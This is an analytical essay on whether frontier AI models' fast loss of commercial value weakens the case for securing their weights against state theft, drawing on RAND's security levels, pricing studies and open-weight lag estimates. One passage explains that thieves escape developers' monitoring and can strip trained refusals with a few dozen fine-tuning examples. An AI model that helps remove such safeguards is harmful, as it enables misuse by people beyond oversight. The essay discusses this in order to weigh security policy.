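# Does the short commercial life of frontier AI models weaken the case for guarding their weights?

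## What the argument says and what it assumes

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model on huge quantities of text and other data, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep control of the weights of their frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time) and sell access to them. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want copies. How much a company should spend to stop them is still debated in AI policy, because protection against the most capable states would be expensive and would slow the company's own research.

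One line of reasoning holds that an AI company need not spend much on guarding its weights, because frontier models go out of date within months, the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, and free models follow close behind. Weights worth a fortune this spring may therefore earn little by next spring. This argument mixes claims about markets, about how companies behave and about how they ought to behave, which need different kinds of evidence.

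### What a thief gains and still lacks

Most leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers can only send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, for free. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most advanced open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only several months. Stealing a closed model's weights gives one outsider the same kind of access that everyone already has to open-weight models.

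That position is valuable because the thief reaches it without paying to develop the model. The American research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). To run the copy, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its network). RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could perhaps be inferred from them.

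The thief also escapes supervision. Developers filter what goes into and comes out of their models and watch accounts for signs of misuse, two of the safeguards that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Someone who runs a private copy can leave these out. A stolen copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into its weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes. The same paper notes that researchers have also removed refusals from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the service that let customers train it further on their own examples. Still, a developer can watch a service like that and switch it off. It can do neither with a stolen copy, which the thief can strip of its safeguards and pass on to anyone.

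Stealing the weights does not give a thief an AI industry. Half a cent per thousand tokens is trivial for someone with one narrow purpose, such as finding flaws in a particular piece of software, but not for a country that wants to serve millions of people. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) considered a future in which developers improve their models mainly by having them compute for longer on each question. In that future, a thief who used a stolen model as widely as people use the leading ones would spend far more on running it than its training had cost. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, adds that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Weights also reveal little beyond the architecture about how the developer built the model. The thief does not get the research staff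 or their algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind the models), and so does not get the next model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted defences by the attackers they should defeat. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
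| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can mount more than a hundred a year |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

SL5 requires the weights to be kept on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of defence, except when the model is serving users. In 2024 RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about how to stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state that had made stealing the weights a priority.

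Developers do not publish their security levels. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, read their published policies from around 2025 as plans for SL3 or SL4 at most, even for very powerful future models. If these assessments are about right, companies have a gap in their defenses against the strongest states. RAND's scale matches security measures to attackers but does not specify which attackers a given model needs protection from, so it does not settle whether companies should close that gap.

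### The argument in five steps

The case for leaving the gap open can be put like this:

1. A frontier model's commercial value falls fast.
2. Open-weight rivals speed the fall.
3. Developers spend on security in proportion to what they stand to lose.
4. So developers spend little on stopping states.
5. That low spending is therefore reasonable.

A model's weights lose commercial value only because customers now have something better or cheaper to buy. They do not wear out as a delivery van does, so a model from two years ago still does exactly what it did then.

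Open-weight rivals limit what a developer can charge, because few customers will pay a premium for an ability they can download. RAND observes that once a developer has published a model's weights, securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. But a rival's release leaves the developer's own weights unpublished, and the rival's model may be worse at the tasks that matter, so the closed model keeps any advantage it still has until the rival catches up.

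The claim about proportionate spending describes how companies behave, and it implies low spending only if a company counts only the lost earnings of the one model on sale. A company that also feared for its reputation or its future models would have more at stake. If SL5 cost next to nothing, even a small loss would be worth preventing, so the argument also assumes, usually without saying so, that stopping state attackers is expensive. This assumption is well supported. In AI Lab Watch's assessment, SL5 would be very costly, mainly because it would slow development, and a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive.

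The step to low spending on protection against *states* has a further difficulty. A criminal who sold cheap access to a stolen model might take some of the developer's customers, but an intelligence agency that ran its copy in secret would take none. The developer's commercial loss could therefore be small even on the day of release, when the model is worth the most, and a company might underspend on protection against states even if its models held their value for a decade. The argument predicts low spending, but so do several other explanations, so observing it does little to show that depreciation is the cause.

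### Explaining low spending and justifying it

Steps 1 to 4 amount to the claim that depreciation is the reason, or a large part of it, that companies spend little on stopping states from stealing model weights. Step 5 is the claim that companies are right to spend so little. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as an economist can explain why a factory does not filter its smoke without approving of the pollution.

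The private loss from a theft is the developer's own loss of sales, competitive position and reputation. The social loss is the total loss to everyone, including the developer. Theft can also damage the competitiveness of the developer's country, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes adversaries who might wipe out years of technological advantage by stealing weights. Harm to the victims of an attack carried out with a stolen model is part of the social loss too, but it does not appear in the developer's accounts.

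RAND made a similar distinction when it explained why it had proposed fixed levels. General security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considered this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem when its security has broad consequences for society. Both conditions apply to frontier developers.

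Depreciation directly affects only the private loss, so the justifying claim needs another premise. One possible premise is that the social loss shrinks along with the price, because an overtaken model gives attackers little they could not find elsewhere. That is an empirical claim, and a doubtful one, since a model can remain dangerous after its price falls. Another possible premise is that a company need only look after its own interests. But then "reasonable" means no more than "prudent for the shareholders", and step 5 only restates step 4 in approving terms.

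### Who comes close to holding it

Nobody appears to have set out all five steps in one place, so the argument is pieced together here from writers who accept some of the steps. Most of these writers reject the conclusion.

Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) provides much of the material for the argument. Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, uses "security doomer" for a person who thinks that AI systems cannot be protected from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. He concedes several points to such people. He wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main field of competition, and that companies are "rightly" cost-conscious. A company could not sustain a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor.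 Firms therefore tighten security gradually, as far as they think they can, and he expected the result to fall short of stopping sophisticated states. He also noted that a company's loss from a hack can be smaller than society's. If the public never finds out, users and national security may suffer while the company loses nothing.

This is close to step 4, but the reasoning differs. In Brundage's essay, a short lead increases the burden of security because a company that slows down loses ground to its competitors. In the depreciation argument, it reduces the benefit of security because stolen weights soon lose their value. Brundage does not write that weights lose value as they age, or that falling prices make them less worth guarding. He applies "rightly" to watching costs, not to leaving the best models open to theft.

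He reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that some weights will always be worth protecting very well and that weight security is achievable for the most capable models. Almost nobody needs direct access to the file, even inside the company, so engineers can design systems that let people use a model without being able to copy it. He wants governments to help pay for the research, because companies may not capture all of its benefits. He would not protect everything, because most algorithmic secrets are too easy to carry out in one's head and many AI systems do not need such protection. He also answers an objection, similar to step 2, that weights cannot matter much if DeepSeek could replicate OpenAI's o1 model for a few million dollars. He replies that the true cost was far higher and that more expensive American models would be more capable than DeepSeek's.

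The security engineer Alec Muffett comes closest to making the justifying claim, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* (2025). RAND had written that protecting frontier models would become more important as they became more capable, and Muffett answered that it would become less important. He argues from the history of Unix, an operating system whose source code AT&T licensed to universities under severe restrictions that they largely ignored. The struggle lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when the free system Linux became a credible replacement and the secrecy stopped mattering. He expects openness to win again. But he does not discuss what anyone would lose from a theft or how companies set their budgets, so he leaves out the middle steps of the argument. The value of the Unix source code was also mostly commercial, so its history is a poor guide to a model that could help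 someone carry out an attack.

Ord estimated how fast the value of stolen weights falls, assuming that training runs stop growing and progress comes from computing longer on each answer. In that case, stealing weights saves the thief only the cost of training an equivalent model, which he took to be falling about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. At that rate, if stealing a model saves $100 million today, stealing it a year later would save $25 million, and a year after that about $6 million. The estimate measures the thief's saving, which may not track the developer's earnings. It also depends on training runs no longer growing, because if they keep growing, each new model is worth more to steal than the last.

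Banerjee uses the open-weight premise explicitly, writing that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin". However, he is discussing what a thief could get by selling the weights to another state, and he doesn't say what developers should spend on protecting them. He also makes an exception for an unreleased model that the developer uses internally, if it greatly speeds up AI research.

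Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar concession in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but that stealing a later and far more powerful system would be a disaster, and that the defences would take years to build. He rejected the view that leaks are tolerable as long as American companies stay ahead by moving faster, calling it mistaken or at least far too risky. He attributed weak security to a tragedy of the commons, an explanation that does not depend on depreciation. A measure that slows one company by 10% may hurt it against its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay.

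In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, whether the next generation of models limits the value of stolen weights. Nevo thought the point was relevant to economic and strategic competition between countries, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He did not accept the point for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so when the company has a better one a few months later.

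## How quickly a model loses its commercial value

The argument starts from the claim that a frontier model's commercial value falls fast. This loss of earning power to better or cheaper models is called economic depreciation. In accounting, depreciation means spreading an asset's cost over its expected useful life, so a company can write a model down to nothing while customers are still paying for it.

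Chips lose value too, because newer ones do more for the same money. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. New chips therefore offer more than twice the performance per dollar of chips bought two years ago. But the owner of an older chip can run any model on it, so when a new model replaces an old one, the developer moves its chips to the new model and loses only the income from the old one.

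### The fastest depreciating asset

Investors have a slogan that AI models are the fastest depreciating asset in history. It goes back to Eric Vishria, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark. The version circulating in November 2023 covered only models that lacked extensive training on human feedback and access to high-quality proprietary data, but later users of the phrase dropped that condition. The notes to a podcast interview, 20VC's *Eric Vishria, General Partner @Benchmark Capital* (2024), give his view as "fastest commoditising asset in history". That is a slightly different claim, because a product becomes a commodity when buyers no longer care whose version they get, which can happen to a new product as easily as to an old one.

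Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, observed in 2024 that airlines try to keep their planes flying for 20 to 30 years, while developers struggle to keep a model going for 20 to 30 weeks. One reason is that customers can easily switch models. A company that changes its AI model has to adjust only the parts of its software that call the model and then test the results, whereas one that has built its software around React, Meta's free toolkit for user interfaces, must retrain staff and rewrite code to leave it.

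The slogan was still in use in February 2026. In Newcomer's *The Fastest Depreciating Asset in History, Is Also the Most Valuable?* (2026), the venture capitalist Jeremy Levine argued that Anthropic and the other top AI developers might nevertheless end up among the world's most valuable companies. The slogan gives no rate of depreciation, and it is a poor guide to what a developer stands to lose, because a company can prosper while each of its products loses value quickly.

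### Why a rival's progress lowers a model's value

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, worked out a theory of how this happens. They treat a model's capability as a stock of capital, K, which a company builds up from computing power and data. Customers compare the capability and price of every model on offer, and each customer also has tastes of its own. These assumptions lead to a standard formula for a company's share of the market:

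share = K^θ · e^(−p) ÷ (the sum of K^θ · e^(−p) over all companies)

Here p is the price per token, and θ measures how much customers care about capability. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, equal prices and a quarter of the market each. If one doubles its model's capability and nobody changes prices, its share rises to about 65%. The other three drop to about 12% each, although their models have not changed.

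Two more equations describe how the stock of capital changes over time. The law of motion is:

dK/dt = F(C, D) − δK

F(C, D) is the new capability that a company produces from computing power C and data D, and δ is the rate at which its existing stock depreciates. Economists usually treat δ as a constant. Zhang and Zhang make it depend on what the rest of the industry does:

δ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ · max(0, gap)

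The first term, δ₀, represents server wear and code upkeep. The frontier of technology grows at the rate g, so even a market leader loses δ₁g each year if it stops improving. The last term applies only to companies behind the leader and grows with the size of the gap.

Zhang and Zhang first assume that a rival's progress makes a company's own capability worth less, and later derive the same result from the market-share formula, but the derivation works only for companies with less than half of the market. A company with more than half has more to gain from a further improvement once a rival starts to catch up, although its sales still fall. The equation for δ is an approximation that holds when all companies are growing at about the same speed, so it suits gradual progress better than sudden leaps. They also assume that the frontier grows 10% a year.

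The paper's numbers are less trustworthy than the mechanism it describes. It derives δ₁ as 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of companies. With four companies, δ₁ is about 2.9, so a leader that stopped improving would depreciate at about 37% a year if the frontier grew by 10% a year. The simulation uses 1.5 instead, which gives 23%. The paper presents the simulated leader's 23% annual loss of market share as confirmation, but that rate was an input to the simulation. It also reports that the leader's share fell from 25% to almost nothing within three years, although about half of that share would have remained at 23% a year. The 8% used for δ₀ comes from the service life of chips, which is unrelated to weights. The assumed 10% frontier growth is also slow. For a leader's model to lose half its value in four months, the formula would require the frontier to grow by about 70% a year.

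Zhang and Zhang define K as capability, but their law of motion subtracts depreciation from it, as though a neglected model became less able. Elsewhere they write that the weights do not change, so only the model's earning power can be shrinking. A thief who takes the weights gets the capability, which does not shrink. Zhang and Zhang mention weight theft as one way a company's capital can leak, but no term in their equations represents it.

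### What GPT-5 earned in four months

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading product from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's income and costs for that period from public reporting on its finances. In March 2026 they revised their figures, raising the cost of serving users and lowering the cost of marketing. In those four months OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to serve its users, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had also agreed to pay Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, which probably pushed it into a loss.

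Sevilla and his co-authors were testing a claim by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman and Amodei say that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that the companies lose money only because they are already spending more on the next one. For example, if a model cost $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion, its developer still loses money in a year when it spends $5 billion on the successor.

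GPT-5 appears to have fallen short of this standard. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launch, more than twice the gross profit made during the model's tenure. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the short tenure to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's underlying model within three months.

The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge. OpenAI does not publish accounts for single models, so the revenue figure covers everything it sold in those months, including the older GPT-4o. Nobody can say exactly which research belongs to which model either. Work on earlier models such as o1 probably helped produce GPT-5, which would make the true cost higher than $5 billion, but part of the $5 billion probably helped develop GPT-5's successors. Including GPT-5.2 does not reverse the result. Its first three months added roughly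 $2 billion of gross profit, bringing the total to $4 billion, but development costs had by then passed $7 billion. Three more months of sales might have closed the gap if the true cost was near the bottom of that estimate. An unprofitable model may still be a good investment, because it attracts customers and helps a company raise money for the next model.

For security, the timing of the income matters more than the dispute about profit. OpenAI had already spent the $5 billion when GPT-5 went on sale, so a theft could only reduce the gross profit still to come. At roughly $500 million a month, that was $2 billion at launch and $500 million when GPT-5 had one month left. Even if Altman and Amodei are right that models pay for themselves, a model's remaining income would still shrink on this timetable.

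The same figures also show that OpenAI lost little when a successor replaced GPT-5 after four months. Monthly revenue averaged about $1.5 billion during those months, then rose to $1.7 billion in December and $2.1 billion in February.

### How long models led in 2026

OpenAI released new models faster in 2026. GPT-5.2 had been the default for about three months when Sevilla and colleagues revised their study. GPT-5.5 was out by 1 June, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) used it in a comparison, and GPT-5.6 Luna followed by the end of July. On 12 September Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had set records. By 17 November it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which shared the top of its capabilities index with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI released at least four newer versions in a little over eleven months, an average of one every three months or less.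 Most of these dates are when reports appeared rather than when models were released, so how long each model led is uncertain, but GPT-6 Astra probably led OpenAI's range for only two or three months.

Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the top score on the capabilities index passed from one company to another. Globaia doesn't date the count. If it runs to late 2026, the lead moved to a different company every three to four months on average, not counting the times a company beat its own record.

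Weights may become outdated more slowly than version numbers suggest. Sevilla and colleagues counted GPT-5.1 as part of GPT-5, but they treated GPT-5.2 as a new model because it had more recent knowledge and reportedly a new architecture. Some later releases may be existing weights with further training, in which case a copy stolen just before an update would be closer to the new version than the names suggest. Tenure also measures only a model's time in the lead, and a model can stay on sale and earn income after that, as GPT-4o did after GPT-5 appeared.

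### The price of a fixed level of ability

Once rivals overtake a model, its developer can charge only what customers would pay elsewhere for the same ability. The inference price is what users pay to run a model, usually per million tokens. The most quoted statistic in this debate is the fall in that price for a given level of ability.

In 2025 Epoch AI researchers estimated that fall at 9-fold to 900-fold a year between April 2023 and March 2025, depending on the benchmark and the score (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*). A later Epoch AI newsletter, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), questioned the estimate because it did not account for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and because it was unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that had trained on the test questions or similar ones. The newsletter's own rough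 estimate was 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a fuller update published in September, tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. In early 2025 an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. This fall of more than 700-fold is an extreme case. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen less than 50-fold over the same time.

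Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a fall of about 1.3-fold a year to hardware and about 3-fold a year to better algorithms in open-weight models. Raw prices fall faster because they also reflect companies' pricing decisions and the extra training that lets a small model do a large one's work. One form of this training is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers.

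List prices have fallen much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched about 21,000 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of that fall came in 2025. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimate dropped to about 29% a year, with an interval that included no fall. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) grouped models by price class. The price of economy models halved in 1.10 years and that of mid-range models in 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear downward trend.

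Converted to a common scale, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | What stays the same | What $1 becomes after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Benchmark score | 0.1 to 11 cents |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Level of capability | 10 to 20 cents |
| Roodman, September 2026 | Benchmark score, reached in the cheapest way | 8 cents |
| Zhu, all models on sale | Capability | 60 cents |
| Zhu, each model's own price | The model | 93 cents |
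| Du, economy models | Price class | 53 cents |
| Du, mid-range models | Price class | 64 cents |

Roodman's and Zhu's estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Roodman follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest way of getting a result, including models that use fewer tokens per answer. Zhu averages the price per token across every model on sale. But even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on how capable a model had to be to qualify. Shorter answers and the choice of period and benchmarks probably explain some of the remaining difference. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it fell, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch's lowest prices, so they cannot refute the 13-fold figure.

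Neither number measures how fast a model depreciates. Roodman's shows how much a buyer could save by switching at every opportunity, and many buyers don't switch that often. Benchmark scores may also overstate the quality of the cheap substitutes. The February newsletter warned that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general use, so a customer who relies on a model for difficult work may have good reason to keep paying for the original.

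### Why the newest model stays expensive

Customers who want the best model have seen few of these savings. Zhu found that new models enter the market at prices close to those of the models they surpass. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year over the period, so the whole fall in the price of a given level of capability came from better models being released at similar prices. The price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year. Since developers seldom cut a model's price by much, on this evidence a model loses value mainly because customers leave it. Zhu's data leave out private discounts to large customers, so they may miss some price cuts.

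In the spring of 2026, the leading American developers charged roughly $2 to $5 per million input tokens and $12 to $25 per million output tokens for their flagship models. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) reviewed three years of prices and found that flagship prices had fallen and then risen, and that budget models had also become more expensive again. IMD, a business school, says intelligence becomes cheap "with a lag", because the price of last year's ability falls towards zero while this year's stays expensive. It cites Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding tool that cost $500 to $2,000 per user per month.

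Open-weight models were much cheaper. Outside companies typically charged about $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and DeepSeek itself offered a temporary 75% discount. The American flagships cost three to seven times the undiscounted price for output tokens. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months in the first half of 2026, so customers were getting fairly recent capabilities at these prices.

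That premium has survived the competition so far. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because closed developers also keep lowering the cost of each level of ability. The closed developers' revenue fits his view. China's six leading AI firms, several of which publish open-weight models, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. However, this comparison understates the use of open models, since anyone may run them without paying the company that made them.

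A shortage of computing power helps keep prices up. In June 2026, Epoch AI informally estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold. In November a more specialised measure, the capacity to run AI agents, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for chips still exceeded supply. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported in March that business spending on AI was rising even as prices fell, and that developers might raise prices to show profits before going public.

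Zhang and Zhang's pricing formula adds a premium that climbs steeply as demand approaches a company's capacity. In their simulation, customers buy 1.42% more tokens when the price falls by 1%, because cheaper tokens lead them to build software that uses many more tokens for each task. Revenue therefore rises when prices fall.

The chip shortage's effect on older models is less clear. Customers who cannot get enough access to the newest model may keep using its predecessor, so the developer would earn income from the older model for longer. But a developer short of chips also has a reason to use them for whichever model brings in the most income per chip, which will often be the new one.

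### What falling prices mean for a thief

A thief who wants to sell access to a stolen model competes in the same market as its developer but has only an old model. The price of a given ability falls largely because developers build new models that need less computing power. Better chips and better software for serving models, such as methods that compress a model's working memory, will make the stolen copy cheaper to run, but they won't make the model itself smaller. The thief could distil it into a smaller model, but that takes skill, more computing power and time, during which the price keeps falling.

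Suppose the thief can charge $1 for some amount of work that costs 50 cents to run. At Roodman's rate, the market price of that work drops to 53 cents after three months and 28 cents after six. If the running cost falls only as fast as chips improve, it will be about 45 cents after three months and 41 cents after six, so the thief will be losing money within half a year. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, the price after a year is 60 cents and the running cost about 34 cents, so the thief is still making a profit.

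A stolen model could lose its resale value in months or in years, depending on how readily its customers would switch to something cheaper. Buyers who send routine work through an automated service can easily change models and would probably leave early. Buyers who want a stolen model to avoid the developer's supervision have fewer alternatives and might pay more than the ordinary market price.

Low resale income deters only thieves who want money. An intelligence agency that uses its copy in secret needs to consider only the cost of running the model. The current shortage makes chips harder to find, but the running cost falls as chips and software improve.

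## How far open-weight models are behind

The argument's second step is that free rivals make a model lose value faster. How much faster depends partly on how soon they arrive. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, depending largely on which abilities people tested and when.

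### Counting the days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models' scores on an index built for tracking them over time. He measured an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

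By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the 29 days since. The best one available was still at the level closed models had reached at the start of September. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes stronger weights, then drops at once, so a figure taken on release day shows it at its lowest. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 60 days, and each was 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would climb from 64 to 124 days before each drop and average 94.

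Among earlier models on Raschka's chart, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. A customer who cannot use Chinese models, for legal or political reasons, therefore waits about twice as long for a free substitute.

All these figures measure past gaps. A developer that has just launched a model would like to know how soon an open-weight model will match it, but nobody can measure that in advance. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and we cannot tell from the 93-day figure how long that lead will last.

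### Four months or six

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 is an average over the days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. They used a statistical test because the scores on Epoch's capabilities index are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

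This test is lenient, because a model that is probably worse can still pass it. When the researchers required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. Raschka's method is closer to this stricter version.

The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap can therefore be described as four, six or eight months.

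Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag differently, using data from the research group METR. METR estimates the longest task, in hours of human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. When the best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model could manage one of about seven hours.

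Open-weight models have a shorter average lag than Chinese models, though people sometimes treat the two lags as the same. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. On the same index, open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. One reason for the difference is that Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models early in that period.

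### Public tests make the lag look shorter

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can also raise a public score by building practice environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks. Private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret, are harder to prepare for.

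In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The lag is the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, to when an open-weight model passed the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

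The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower the scores. Some of the benchmarks were also only partly private, and a few closed developers had more access to them than their rivals did. On the other hand, even private benchmarks use tasks that are easy to mark, while ordinary work is often harder to assess. Cloutier and his co-authors found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its models and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

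Developers' own announcements are the least reliable guide. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot, and beat Fable 5 on 12. A government test of the model's hacking skills, published a week after the announcement, gave a much less favorable result.

### Different abilities, different lags

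How far a model is behind can depend on which ability is measured. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it. Its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

Even within cybersecurity, the size of the gap depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models released four months before it. The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must break into step by step.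 On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gave the ranges less weight because it had few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

In October, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on a version of its index that covers only cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Epoch AI warned that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

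Timing may explain much of why this figure looks worse than the British one. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October. Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about GLM-5.3 on 21 August, eight weeks before Epoch AI published its result. When it was released, GLM-5.3 was probably less than five months behind on the same index.

| Measurement | Ability tested | When the clock stops | Lag |
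|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Release of the weights | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 29 days after release | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Every day from January to May, averaged | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Nine public benchmarks, spring 2026 | Mixed | Release of the open-weight model | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, spring 2026 | Mixed | Release of the open-weight model | 8 to 10 months |
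| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | Release of the model | 6 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Release of the model | 4 months |
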